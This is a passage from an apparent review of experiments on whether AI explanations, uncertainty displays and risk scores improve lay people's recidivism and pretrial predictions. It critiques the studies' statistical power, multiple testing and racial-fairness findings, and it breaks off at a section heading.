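People could also agree with right predictions more often than wrong ones without paying any attention to the model. Suppose someone ignores every prediction and is right 64% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong. That person will agree with 64% of the model's right predictions and only 36% of its wrong ones. Participants did not give an answer before seeing the prediction, so the experiment cannot distinguish this agreement from a real ability to spot errors. In any case, participants in the recidivism task did not, on average, reject wrong predictions selectively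 enough to match the model's accuracy.

A similar problem affects the paper's finding that the model's accuracy was the best predictor of a participant's accuracy. Participants may have done well because they followed good predictions, or because cases that are easy for a model are also easy for people. The analysis leaves out the groups that saw no predictions, which could have helped distinguish these two possibilities.

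People who saw a prediction were slightly more confident than those who did not, and the anchor did not raise confidence further. Participants tended to be right more often on the cases where they felt more confident.

Anchors did not noticeably slow people down either. The median participant finished all 60 cases in 18 minutes, or about 18 seconds per case, including the confidence rating and the feedback. A rule takes time to read and compare with the facts, so many participants may have skimmed or skipped it. When asked about their strategy, 80 of the people who saw predictions mentioned only the facts about the person, 39 mentioned both the facts and the AI, and 16 said they mainly followed the AI.

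### What a study of this size could miss

The researchers chose the sample size to have more than an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They write that neither low statistical power nor a ceiling on performance explains why anchors showed no benefit. They are right about the ceiling, since participants' performance was far from perfect, but the claim about power holds only for fairly large effects.

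Scores in the unaided recidivism group had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. With that much variation, a comparison of two groups of 50 has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5.2 points, and a somewhat lower chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. That difference is nearly the whole gap between the participants and the model. Even if an anchor had brought people almost up to the model's level, the study would have missed the improvement at least one time in five. It would have missed a two-point gain about four times in five.

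Any gain from explanations is also most likely to be small. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled many such experiments and estimated that explanations improve people's accuracy by about 0.09 standard deviations over predictions alone. In the recidivism task, that would be less than one percentage point, and a study would need more than 1,900 people per group to detect it reliably.

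The income result is even less conclusive. Schemmer and colleagues give an interval for the anchor's effect that runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of about seven, so the explanation may have had no effect, or it may have helped more than the prediction itself.

### Participants, cases, feedback and anchors

The participants were lay people who received $4 each, and the paper mentions no bonus for accuracy. A judge has more reason to read an explanation closely and more knowledge to check it against. For example, a judge may know that a particular charge is often dropped, while most online participants could only compare the rule with the few facts on the screen. The model had used largely the same facts, so participants had little basis for correcting it.

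Balancing the cases made little difference to the recidivism task, because nearly half of the defendants in ProPublica's file had a new arrest. But it limits how far the result applies to rarer outcomes, such as violent rearrest, where people tend to predict far too many offences. A prediction could help more there by correcting that tendency. This experiment provides no evidence on whether a rule would add anything to the prediction in such cases.

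Feedback could have made the explanations either less or more useful. Lin and colleagues found that feedback slightly improved unaided predictions on similar cases. It also let participants learn how often the model was wrong, which may have left less for an explanation to add. But it gave them a chance, which judges rarely have, to learn which rules tended to accompany the model's mistakes.

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues more broadly that researchers cannot fairly call a decision bad unless participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know how common each outcome is, how the prediction relates to the outcome, and how researchers will score their answers. Only seven of 39 suitable studies the paper examined from 2018 to 2021 gave participants enough information in every condition. Alufaisan and her co-authors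 do not mention telling people the model's accuracy or the share of reoffenders. Participants could estimate both from the feedback, but only slowly, since each case reveals one outcome. This makes it hard to blame them for using the model poorly, but the comparison between groups still measures the effect of adding an anchor under these conditions.

The choice of anchors may matter most. The researchers picked them because Ribeiro and colleagues had shown that people with anchors could predict a model's output more accurately and quickly. Predicting what a model will do is a different task from judging whether it is right. An anchor with 95% precision nearly guarantees the model's prediction, but the model may be right about only 69% of the people the rule covers, and the rule doesn't indicate which predictions are wrong. Readers can also infer from the rule that the remaining facts hardly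 affect the prediction, which could discourage them from checking those facts for signs of a mistake. An explanation that showed evidence on both sides might have worked differently, and Alufaisan and her co-authors accept that their result may not extend to other methods or datasets.

Alufaisan and colleagues think that extra information, even when relevant, does not necessarily improve decisions, because people have limited attention and often rely on a few cues. They conclude that the form of the answer cannot explain the earlier disagreement, since they used a simple choice and still found no clear benefit. They suggest that explanations may help only when the material is highly intuitive, such as photographs of food. Because the samples were small, this is a hypothesis for later studies to test.

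### Displaying uncertainty instead of reasons

Four of the five researchers later tried showing participants how uncertain each prediction was, in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023). They used data on income, credit and student performance, but not recidivism. To estimate the uncertainty, they made 100 slightly altered copies of each person's record, ran the model on all of them, and recorded how much the predicted probability varied.

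In the first experiment, 445 people worked without AI, with a prediction, or with a prediction and a display of its uncertainty. As before, they chose between two answers and received feedback. Predictions improved accuracy, and the uncertainty display improved it a little more (p = 0.049). This extra gain was about a quarter of a standard deviation, with roughly 150 people in each of the two groups. With 50 in each, as in the anchor study's comparisons, a gain of that size would probably not have reached significance. People's confidence matched their accuracy best in the group with the display.

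A second experiment, with 600 people, compared four ways of displaying the uncertainty and found no meaningful difference. Few people beat the AI in either experiment. In the first, two of 150 did so with the prediction alone and seven of 148 with the uncertainty display. The researchers think this is because people and the AI had the same information. If a prediction has a 60% chance of being right, rejecting it helps only if the person's own judgement is right more than 60% of the time in such cases.

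A court could not adopt this method as it stands, because the researchers knew the correct answers and used them to check that their uncertainty estimates were good before showing the estimates to anyone. They write that without those answers their approach "would be reckless and naive". An agency could test uncertainty estimates on past defendants, but it would have to trust that they were also accurate for the person at the hearing.

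Marusich has since returned to explanations in words, with the 2026 experiment on language-model explanations described earlier. In the position paper *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues call for better measures of AI confidence and for research on how to help people use them. One technique they discuss is having people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation.

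## Green and Chen, and Ibrahim and colleagues: accuracy, self-assessment and racial fairness

An explanation could help a judge recognise an unreliable score, or treat Black and white defendants more alike, even if it leaves accuracy unchanged. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) proposed a way to test for such benefits. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) used it to compare SHAP attributions with counterfactuals in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*

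### Three requirements for aided predictions

Engineers call a system "human-in-the-loop" when people help a machine produce its output, for instance by labelling data. In court the judge makes the decision and the tool helps, so Green and Chen call this arrangement "algorithm-in-the-loop". On this view, what matters about a tool is how it changes people's decisions. They set three requirements:

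- Accuracy: people should predict better with the tool than without it.
- Reliability: people should be able to judge how well they and the tool are doing, and should rely on the tool more when it is accurate.
- Fairness: people should respond to the tool in the same way whatever the defendant's race, gender or other sensitive attributes.

The first requirement compares aided people only with unaided ones, so Green and Chen also included an unexplained score in their experiment.

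### Six ways of showing a score

Green and Chen built a pretrial tool from the records of 47,141 people charged with felonies in large American counties between 1990 and 2009. All had been released before trial, and 29.8% missed court or were arrested again. The tool applied boosted trees to five facts about each person: age, type of offence, earlier arrests, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates. Its AUC of 0.66 was typical of deployed tools. It did not use race or gender, but the descriptions that participants read included both because judges see them too.

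In March 2019, 1,156 online participants each estimated the risk for 40 defendants, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They earned a bonus based on the Brier score. Green and Chen subtract the Brier score from 1, so higher is better in their results, and always answering 50% scores 0.75.

| Condition | What participants saw | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Description of the defendant | 0.750 | 0 |
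| Unexplained score | Description and the tool's estimate | 0.774 | 0.46 |
| Default | The same, with the tool's estimate already filled in as the answer | No significant difference from the unexplained score | – |
| Explanation | The same as the unexplained score, plus the facts that notably raised or lowered the estimate | No significant difference from the unexplained score | – |
| Predict first | Description, then the tool's estimate and a chance to revise | 0.782 | 0.60 |
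| Feedback | Description and the tool's estimate, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.01 |
| Tool alone | – | 0.803 | 1 |

The last column expresses each group's improvement as a share of the tool's own advantage over unaided people:

gain = (aided people's score − unaided people's score) / (tool's score − unaided people's score)

For the predict-first group, the gain is 0.032/0.053, or 0.60. A gain of 1 would mean that people matched the tool, and complementary performance would require a gain above 1. Every group performed significantly worse than the tool.

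The explanation group was more accurate than unaided people, so it met the accuracy requirement, but it was not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the score. Green and Chen had hoped that the list of facts would stop people from double counting factors already included in the score.

None of these scores is very good. In the sample that participants saw, 32.3% of defendants missed court or had a new arrest, so someone who answered 30% for everyone would have averaged about 0.781. That is slightly better than the average for people who had the tool's estimate for each case, and about the same as the predict-first group's. Part of the benefit of seeing the tool's estimates may therefore be learning how high the risk usually is, and explaining an individual estimate would add little to that.

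The predict-first group's first answers fit this account. Before seeing the tool's estimate for a case, these participants averaged 0.772, nearly as much as people who could see the estimate. Green and Chen suggest that the group had learned from the tool's estimates for earlier cases. Seeing the estimate for the current case raised their average by another 0.010.

Participants who predicted before seeing the score did slightly better than those shown the score without an explanation (0.03 standard deviations, p = 0.041). An effect this small is significant only if the test treats the roughly 15,000 predictions as independent, although each participant made 40 of them. The same pattern appeared among 732 other participants who predicted loan defaults, which strengthens the evidence. Explanations did not significantly improve predictions in the loan task either.

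Feedback made participants perform worse, which is surprising because Lin and colleagues had found that it helped unaided participants. The outcome of a case is always yes or no, and after the first case many participants began answering as if their estimates should also be 0% or 100%. Answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common. For a defendant with a true risk of 30%, an estimate of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 expected for an estimate of 30%. Alufaisan and colleagues also gave feedback, but their participants chose between two answers and so could not make this mistake.

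### Can people tell when they or the tool are right?

After the task, participants rated the tool's accuracy and their confidence in their own decisions on five-point scales. Green and Chen found no pretrial condition in which more confident participants had predicted better, or in which participants who rated the tool higher had seen it perform better. In the predict-first group, participants rated the tool lower when it had performed better.

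Green and Chen also tested whether people moved further towards the tool's estimate when it was closer to the outcome. People relied on the tool less when it was more accurate, whether they were given a score alone, an explanation or feedback. Green and Chen conclude that courts cannot assume people will catch a tool's errors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made that assumption when it told judges to use their discretion with COMPAS scores.

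These tests are hard to pass. Everyone used the same tool, and its accuracy varied between participants only because each saw a different set of 40 defendants. Only participants in the feedback condition learned the outcomes. Someone who correctly judged the tool's overall accuracy would still have failed, because passing required noticing whether the tool happened to do well on their own 40 cases. However, the results do suggest that people can't tell from a short description which estimates will turn out to be wrong.

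### Different responses to scores for Black and white defendants

Green and Chen first found racial differences in an earlier experiment with 554 participants, which compared only unaided people and people with an unexplained score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how strongly the tool influenced people's estimates:

influence = (aided estimate − unaided estimate) / (tool's estimate − unaided estimate)

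If unaided people put a defendant's risk at 40%, the tool estimates 60% and aided people put it at 54%, the tool's influence is 14/20, or 0.7. When the tool's estimate was lower than that of unaided people, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, so people followed a higher estimate more closely when the defendant was Black.

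A second measure was how participants changed the tool's estimate. They raised it for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants, and lowered it for 29% and 37% respectively. Race no longer predicted these changes once the researchers controlled for facts such as age, current charge and criminal history. Black defendants in the data had more prior arrests and convictions on average, and participants seem to have added risk for a record that the tool had already counted. Much of this gap could therefore arise even if participants ignored race. Race still mattered for the first measure after similar controls.

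In the larger experiment, participants in every condition departed from the tool in a direction less favourable to Black defendants. Green and Chen found a gap of 2.3 percentage points with the unexplained score, 4.1 with feedback and 0.6 when people predicted first. The gap was statistically significant in the explanation condition. Listing what the tool has counted should reduce double counting, but it did not eliminate the gap.

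Predicting first also appeared to reduce the racial difference in influence, from 0.38 to 0.07. Some of this drop may come from how Green and Chen measured influence. They compared each final answer in the predict-first group with the same person's first answer, but compared answers in the other groups with the average answer of unaided people. The predict-first measure therefore excludes any racial difference already present in the first answers. The fall from 2.3 to 0.6 points is better evidence, because they calculated both figures in the same way.

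Other experiments with online participants have not always found racial differences. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, a 2020 paper on how the presentation of race affects such judgments, describes the evidence as mixed and notes that Dressel and Farid did not find that race influenced people's predictions.

A score can also widen a racial gap in detention even when people treat defendants of equal risk equally. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) asked some participants to estimate risk and others to decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Showing participants a score without an explanation made the estimates more accurate and lowered the detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1%. But the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points.

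This happened because people gave risk more weight when they saw a score. The shift lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%. Participants estimated higher risks for Black defendants on average, so the shift helped these defendants less at low risk and hurt them more at high risk. Using simulations, the researchers attributed 1.9 points of the gap to this change in how people weighed risk. An explanation that helped people understand the score perfectly would not necessarily remove this effect.

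Among professionals, scores have both widened and narrowed racial disparities. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research in which Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in American child protection, workers without an algorithm's score were much more likely to investigate reports about low-risk Black children than about other low-risk children, while workers with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. The score may have corrected an exaggerated view of the risk to Black children.

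### Four explanations compared

Ibrahim and colleagues applied the framework to 559 crowdworkers, each of whom rated 30 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data from 0 to 10. The researchers trained their own boosted-tree model on age, earlier convictions, two kinds of juvenile charge, type of offence and whether the current charge was a felony. Its AUC was 0.68. As in Green and Chen's experiments, participants could see each defendant's race and gender, but the model did not use them.

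The study had an unaided group, a group with an unexplained score, and four groups with explanations. Two of these four saw feature attributions based on SHAP, given as lists of facts that raised or lowered the score. The full version ranked all the facts by importance, while the selective version showed only the most important one in each direction.

The other two saw counterfactuals from DiCE, which were three altered versions of the defendant whose scores fell on the other side of the line between high risk and low or medium risk. Diverse counterfactuals could change any of the six facts, while selective ones could change only age, earlier convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

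| Condition | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained score | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Full attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Selective attribution | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Tool alone | 0.80 | 1 |

All four groups given explanations did better than unaided people, but none did significantly better than the group given the score without an explanation. Although their gains were lower than that group's, the paper does not establish that explanations did harm. The published figures imply that unaided people averaged about 0.71, only 0.09 below the tool, so the difference between gains of 0.56 and 0.38 is less than 0.02 on the underlying scale, and the difference between 0.56 and 0.54 is about 0.002.

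Unaided people would have done better by giving everyone a 5, which scores 0.75. They may have had little reason to try hard, since the paper mentions a flat fee of $2.40 and no bonus for accuracy. They may also have been misled by the question, which asked how likely the person was to commit another crime before trial. The public repository for *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* shows that the data came from ProPublica's file of two-year outcomes. Trials often happen sooner than that, so someone who took the question literally would have estimated too low. Every group had the same question, so the comparison between explained and unexplained scores is still fair.

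Participants' comments suggest why the counterfactuals were less popular. One wrote that they showed how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why it decided as it did. Another began to ignore them because they involved very high numbers of convictions, strange crimes or extreme differences in age. Ibrahim and colleagues generated the counterfactuals at random, so a method that looked for smaller changes might have produced more useful ones.

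People rated most of the explanations as moderately useful on average, but those who found an explanation more useful did not make more accurate predictions. Asking judges whether they find an explanation useful is therefore a poor way to tell whether it helps them.

### Where explanations seemed to help

The most promising result is that people shown diverse counterfactuals did significantly better than people shown the unexplained score when the tool gave a high score to someone who did not reoffend, or a low score to someone who did. No other explanation had this effect. The diverse counterfactuals group was also the only one in which people gave the tool higher accuracy ratings when it had been more accurate on their 30 cases.

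One participant's comment suggests how this could work. The participant thought the algorithm was "off base" because it would have lowered a defendant's score if he had more juvenile misdemeanour charges. Only the diverse counterfactuals could change juvenile charges, so this participant must have been in that group. More charges should not normally make someone look safer, so an explanation that reveals this behaviour gives the reader a good reason to distrust the score. A SHAP list might not have revealed it, because it would only have shown that juvenile charges mattered.

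The diverse-counterfactual group may have done better on the tool's mistakes because it followed the tool less. People who do that will do better when the tool is wrong and worse when it is right. Suppose the tool puts a defendant's risk at 80%. If the defendant does not reoffend, copying the tool scores 0.36 and answering 50% scores 0.75. If the defendant does reoffend, copying scores 0.96 and answering 50% still scores 0.75. The diverse-counterfactual group had a lower overall gain than the group with the unexplained score, so its advantage on the tool's mistakes probably came with losses on other cases. That would be useful to a court only if wrong scores did much more harm than right ones did good.

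Full attributions had a different benefit. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, only participants who saw full attributions rated the tool as fairer when the gap between its false positive rates for Black and white defendants was smaller on their own cases. It is hard to see how they could have known the size of the gap, since nobody told them who had reoffended, and the attributions never mentioned race because the model did not use it. Each participant also saw only about 16 people who did not reoffend, split between Black and white defendants, so one or two defendants could change the gap considerably.

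Being able to judge the tool's fairness did not lead people to use it differently. People in every condition relied on the tool no less when it had treated the Black defendants in their cases worse. They relied on it more when it had been more accurate, but this was equally true of people who saw the score without an explanation, so explanations can't account for this increase. The increase also contradicts what Green and Chen found, perhaps because Green and Chen measured reliance case by case, while Ibrahim and colleagues averaged it over each person's 30 cases.

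### How many tests lie behind each benefit

Whether people could judge themselves and the tool was measured with 25 tests, five for each of the five groups that saw a score. Every group relied more on an accurate tool, which accounts for five positive results. Two of the other 20 tests were positive, one for diverse counterfactuals in judging accuracy and one for full attributions in judging fairness.

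At the usual 5% significance level, a test of a relationship that does not exist gives a positive result in the hoped-for direction about one time in 40. If none of the 20 relationships existed and the tests were independent, the chance of two or more such results would still be about 9%. The finding about the tool's mistakes comes from a separate analysis, which compared each of the four explanations with the unexplained score. The chance of at least one such false result in those four comparisons is about 10%. The paper mentions no correction for the number of tests.

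A significant relationship in one group but not in another also does not prove that the groups differ. To show that diverse counterfactuals improve people's judgment of the tool's accuracy, the researchers would need to test whether the relationship was stronger among people who saw the counterfactuals than among people who saw the unexplained score. They report only whether it was significant within each group.

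In Green and Chen's experiment, one of 30 similar tests across two tasks gave the desired result. With explanations, people relied more on the loan tool when it was more accurate (p = 0.006). If the researchers had studied only loans, this would have looked like a real advantage of explanations. But in the pretrial task, the same kind of explanation was associated with less reliance on accurate estimates.

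The two benefits of diverse counterfactuals are somewhat more credible than two unrelated benefits would be, because someone who can recognise a bad score should also do better when the tool is wrong. Both are worth testing again in an experiment designed for that purpose, with more than the roughly 90 participants per group in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

### Lower scores for Black defendants: bias or correction?

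Green and Chen's participants departed from the tool in ways that were less favourable to Black defendants, but Ibrahim and colleagues found the reverse. In every group that saw a score, participants' answers, relative to the tool's, were lower for Black defendants than for white defendants. On the scale from 0 to 10, this gap ranged from 0.15 with the unexplained score to 0.59 with diverse counterfactuals. The gap differed significantly from zero in each group, but the paper reports no test of whether explanations widened it.

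Some participants lowered the scores on purpose. One assumed that an algorithm programmed by humans would incorporate "a degree of cultural and systemic racism" and therefore tended to reduce its scores for African-American defendants. Ibrahim and colleagues think growing public awareness of algorithmic bias may explain the change since Green and Chen's studies. In the first of those studies, no participant mentioned making such an adjustment. But fewer than half of the participants in the 2023 study answered the optional question about their approach, so it is unclear how common this reasoning was.

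Whether these participants were biased depends on what the score should predict. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* found that differences in arrest rates affected every tool it examined, with a disproportionate effect on Black people. If the aim is to estimate actual offending, a lower score for some Black defendants may be more accurate than the tool's. But the experiment judged participants' predictions against recorded reoffending, and the model was already well calibrated by that standard. A participant who correctly adjusted for biased policing would therefore appear to have made a mistake.

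A justified correction would also depend on the offence, because arrest records may distort the racial comparison in opposite directions for drug and violent crime. Someone who takes a point off every Black defendant's score, whatever the charge, will therefore sometimes introduce an error instead of correcting one. In either case, an observer could not distinguish the adjustment from a preference for one group over another.

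The gap could also arise if people ignored race and moved every score towards the middle, so that an 8 became a 7 and a 2 became a 3. If Black defendants have more high scores, as their longer average records suggest, this would lower their scores on average relative to those of white defendants. The gap would be widest in groups that follow the tool least. On their other measure, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant racial difference in the tool's influence, which fits this explanation. Green and Chen's results do not fit it, because the same habit would have lowered the estimates for Black defendants in their experiments too.

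Explanations did not significantly narrow the gap between people's false positive rates for Black and white defendants. The gap was about as large as when people saw the score alone.

### Explaining the tool's bias directly

Unlike SHAP and DiCE, the chart that Daish and colleagues tested in their 2026 parole experiment was designed to reveal racial bias. It showed how biased the AI supposedly was, in which direction, and which facts contributed. The researchers invented both the bias figures and the AI's recommendations. They made the recommendations right exactly half the time, so following them could not improve anyone's decisions.

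Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the racial gap in accuracy seemed to shrink. The researchers measured this gap as the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy on Black and on white parole candidates. It averaged 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with an unexplained recommendation and 11.1 with the chart. The overall change remained significant after a strict correction for 12 tests.

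The correction doesn't address a design flaw, the unequal number of decisions in each condition. Participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. Chance produces larger racial gaps in accuracy when there are fewer decisions. Someone whose true accuracy is 60% for both races would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, which is close to what the experiment found. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but this calculation suggests that they could account for most or all of the apparent improvement.

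The chart also seemed to make parole denials more accurate. On average, 45% of a participant's denials were correct without AI, and 63% were correct with the chart. The 45% looks too low, because half of the candidates had reoffended, and people who were right 60% of the time overall must have been right in more than half of their combined denials. The average may be low because some participants denied parole to few or none of their eight candidates. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether either benefit is real.

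## Wang and Yin, and Liu and colleagues: following right predictions and rejecting wrong ones

People can gain from a tool that is right more often than Daish and colleagues' AI, provided they can tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested whether four kinds of explanation help people do this, and their results are among the best evidence for explanations in recidivism prediction. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) studied defendants unlike those a tool had learned from, and let users explore the tool by changing the facts about a defendant.

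### Three aims for an explanation

Wang and Yin drew three aims from earlier research. A good explanation should help people understand the model, notice when it is uncertain, and trust it as much as it deserves.

They measured understanding at the end of the experiment with factual questions about the model and a self-rating. To test whether people noticed uncertainty, they included both high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. Someone who notices the difference should rely less on the low-confidence ones.

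To measure trust, Wang and Yin sorted decisions into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. Appropriate trust means following a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one, and the other two are their terms for over-reliance and under-reliance. Liu and colleagues point out that when there are only two possible answers, the share of decisions that show appropriate trust is the same as the person's accuracy.

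The three shares add up to 100%, so over-reliance can fall without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a model is right in 22 of 32 cases. One person follows 18 of the right predictions and 7 of the wrong ones, and gets 21 cases right. A more sceptical person follows 15 of the right predictions and 4 of the wrong ones, and also gets 21 right. The sceptic has less over-reliance but more under-reliance, and is no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

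### Four explanations in two tasks

Wang and Yin ran the same comparison in two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. The researchers chose tasks that differed in familiarity, and 83% of participants in a pilot study reported knowing more about recidivism.

Each participant judged 32 cases. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw the model's and then gave a final answer. A control group saw the model's prediction alone, and four other groups also saw one of these explanations:

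- Feature importance ranks the facts by how much the model relies on them overall, so it is the same for every defendant.
- Feature contribution gives the effect of each fact on the prediction for this defendant, as SHAP and LIME do.
- Nearest neighbours are similar cases that the reader can compare with this one.
- Counterfactuals are changes to the facts that would have reversed the prediction.

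The control group isolates the effect of the explanation. The first answers show what people thought before they saw the model's prediction. Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment did not record this.

Asking people to make a prediction before they see advice may change how they use it. Green and Chen's participants did slightly better when they predicted first, but *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the overall effect of predicting first as "not entirely clear". All of Wang and Yin's groups predicted first, so this cannot explain the differences between them. It could still affect how well the results apply to a court where the judge sees the score immediately.

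### The benefit of feature contribution

In the recidivism task, feature contribution met more of the three aims than the other explanations. *Guided By AI* (2024), a paper on AI assistance in data analysis, summarises the result as evidence that feature contribution made people aware of the model's uncertainty and helped them calibrate their trust. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people calibrate their trust, although they resemble the way people explain decisions to each other.

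In the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the aims.

Feature contribution could help because it can reveal a close call. Suppose a logistic regression starts from even odds, adds 1.2 for a defendant's record and subtracts 1.0 for his age. The total of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% chance of reoffending. For a second defendant, the model adds 1.2 for the record and 0.8 for age, and the total of 2.0 corresponds to 88%. The model predicts reoffending for both, but a reader can see from the contributions that record and age nearly cancel out for the first defendant, while both raise the predicted risk for the second. A chart of feature importance would not show this difference, because it would be the same for both defendants.

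If feature contribution works that way, displaying the probability alone might work as well. *Guided By AI* also describes an income-prediction experiment in which seeing the model's confidence in each prediction helped people calibrate their trust. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations added little to a display of the model's confidence.

This would also help explain why similar explanations did not help in other recidivism experiments. Green and Chen, and Ibrahim and colleagues, gave people lists of the facts that raised or lowered a score and found no significant gain in accuracy over the score alone. Those participants already saw a numerical estimate and could tell when it was near the middle of the scale. Participants in Wang and Yin's task had to answer yes or no, which left more for an explanation to add.

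With four explanations, three aims and two tasks, a benefit had at least 24 chances to appear. If an explanation has no effect, a test at the usual 5% level will still show a benefit about one time in 40, and harm equally often. Over 24 independent tests, the chance of at least one false benefit would be about 45%. However, false benefits would tend to be spread across the four explanations, not concentrated in one.

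Wang and Yin extended the comparison in 2022. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* covers three experiments and two types of model, one more complex than the other. Feature contribution explanations again met more of the aims in the task that people knew more about, even with the more complex model. This makes the finding more credible than the isolated benefits in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, and more relevant to agencies considering machine learning.

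The difference between the tasks suggests that readers need some knowledge of a subject to use an explanation. Most people who are told that four earlier arrests raised a defendant's score can judge whether that makes sense, but few know enough about spruce to judge an explanation based on altitude or soil. If so, judges might benefit more from explanations than the participants did.

Two tasks are too few to establish this, since they differ in more than familiarity. The participants also felt more knowledgeable about recidivism but were not necessarily so. Lin and colleagues found that lay people predict it rather badly, especially when they have to weigh many facts. A person who feels familiar with crime may accept an explanation because it fits a stereotype, which is less likely with an explanation of tree cover.

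If Wang and Yin divided people about equally, each group had roughly 156 people in the recidivism task and 112 in the forest task. With groups of these sizes, they could reliably detect effects of at least about 0.32 standard deviations in the recidivism task and 0.37 in the forest task. Haag's pooled estimate of the effect of explanations on accuracy was 0.09, so Wang and Yin could easily have missed benefits of an ordinary size, particularly in the forest task.

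Better-calibrated trust did not lead to complementary performance. Liu and colleagues list Wang and Yin's study among the studies in which people using a tool seldom outperformed the tool alone.

### A tool that has never seen a young defendant

Liu, Lai and Tan suspected that most experiments make this goal too hard to reach. Researchers usually train a model on a random portion of a set of records and test it on the rest. The people in the test then closely resemble those in the training data, which favors the model. In practice, agencies often use tools on people who differ from those in the training data, as when they adopt a tool from another state. Partly for this reason, the models that Wang and her co-authors moved between Kentucky and Broward County lost accuracy.

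Liu and colleagues reasoned that people might cope with such a change better than a model, because a person might notice when the model keeps applying a pattern that no longer makes sense.

To test this, they used three datasets:

- The COMPAS data, with 7,214 defendants. Participants predicted reoffending within two years.
- Records of 40,551 people charged with felonies in large American counties. Participants predicted whether each would miss court or be arrested again before trial. The data, known as ICPSR after the archive that holds them, come from the same source as those in Green and Chen's experiments.
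- About 205,000 online biographies. Participants guessed which of five professions each person had, such as surgeon or teacher.

They trained each recidivism model only on older defendants, aged at least 26 in the COMPAS data and at least 25 in the pretrial data. They then tested it on other defendants from that age group as the familiar cases and on younger defendants as the unfamiliar cases. For the biographies, they trained the model on longer texts and used texts of under 281 characters as the unfamiliar cases. All three tasks used linear models, which add up weighted inputs.

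### Changing the facts and watching the prediction

Most explanations in earlier experiments were static, so people could read them but not ask anything further. Liu and colleagues built an interactive version that let users change a defendant's details and see whether the prediction changed. A user could move a slider, for instance, to make a defendant ten years older or remove three earlier arrests. In effect, users looked for their own counterfactuals, whereas DiCE chooses them for the reader. A table beside the controls listed the weight of each fact.

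The static version showed the prediction and coloured each fact according to its direction and strength. It gave no numbers.

Each participant first went through a short training phase with a few example cases, and then judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar ones. The six conditions differed in the help that people received in each phase:

| Condition | During training | While judging the 20 cases |
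|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Static | None |
| 3 | Static | Static |
| 4 | Interactive | None |
| 5 | Interactive | Static |
| 6 | Interactive | Interactive |

Each condition had 216 people, for a total of 1,296 per task. The conditions without help during the judging phase tested whether people could learn the model's patterns and then judge on their own.

No group saw a prediction without an explanation. For that comparison, Liu and colleagues refer readers to earlier work, including Green and Chen's.

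### Accuracy for familiar and unfamiliar cases

The table compares people who had no help with the tool alone on the same cases.

| | Familiar: people | Familiar: tool | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial data | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS data | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In the recidivism tasks, half of the defendants in the test had reoffended or broken the terms of release, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On young defendants, both people and the tool did only slightly better than that. People matched the tool there because its accuracy fell much more than theirs did.

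For familiar cases, every group was significantly less accurate than the tool in all three tasks. For unfamiliar defendants, five of the twelve groups in the recidivism tasks (four with the pretrial data and one with the COMPAS data) were slightly more accurate than the tool, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Only two of the five groups could see the tool's predictions while judging. Both worked with the pretrial data and saw static explanations alongside the predictions, but one had trained with static explanations and the other with interactive ones. Of the other three groups, one had never had any help from the tool. The best result with the pretrial data came from people who had trained with the interactive version and then judged without the tool. People who had the tool throughout did slightly worse than the tool itself.

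Bansal and colleagues had suggested that complementary performance is most likely when people and the tool are about equally accurate. People and the tool were about equally accurate on young defendants, but complementary performance still did not clearly appear.

### Errors repaired and errors introduced

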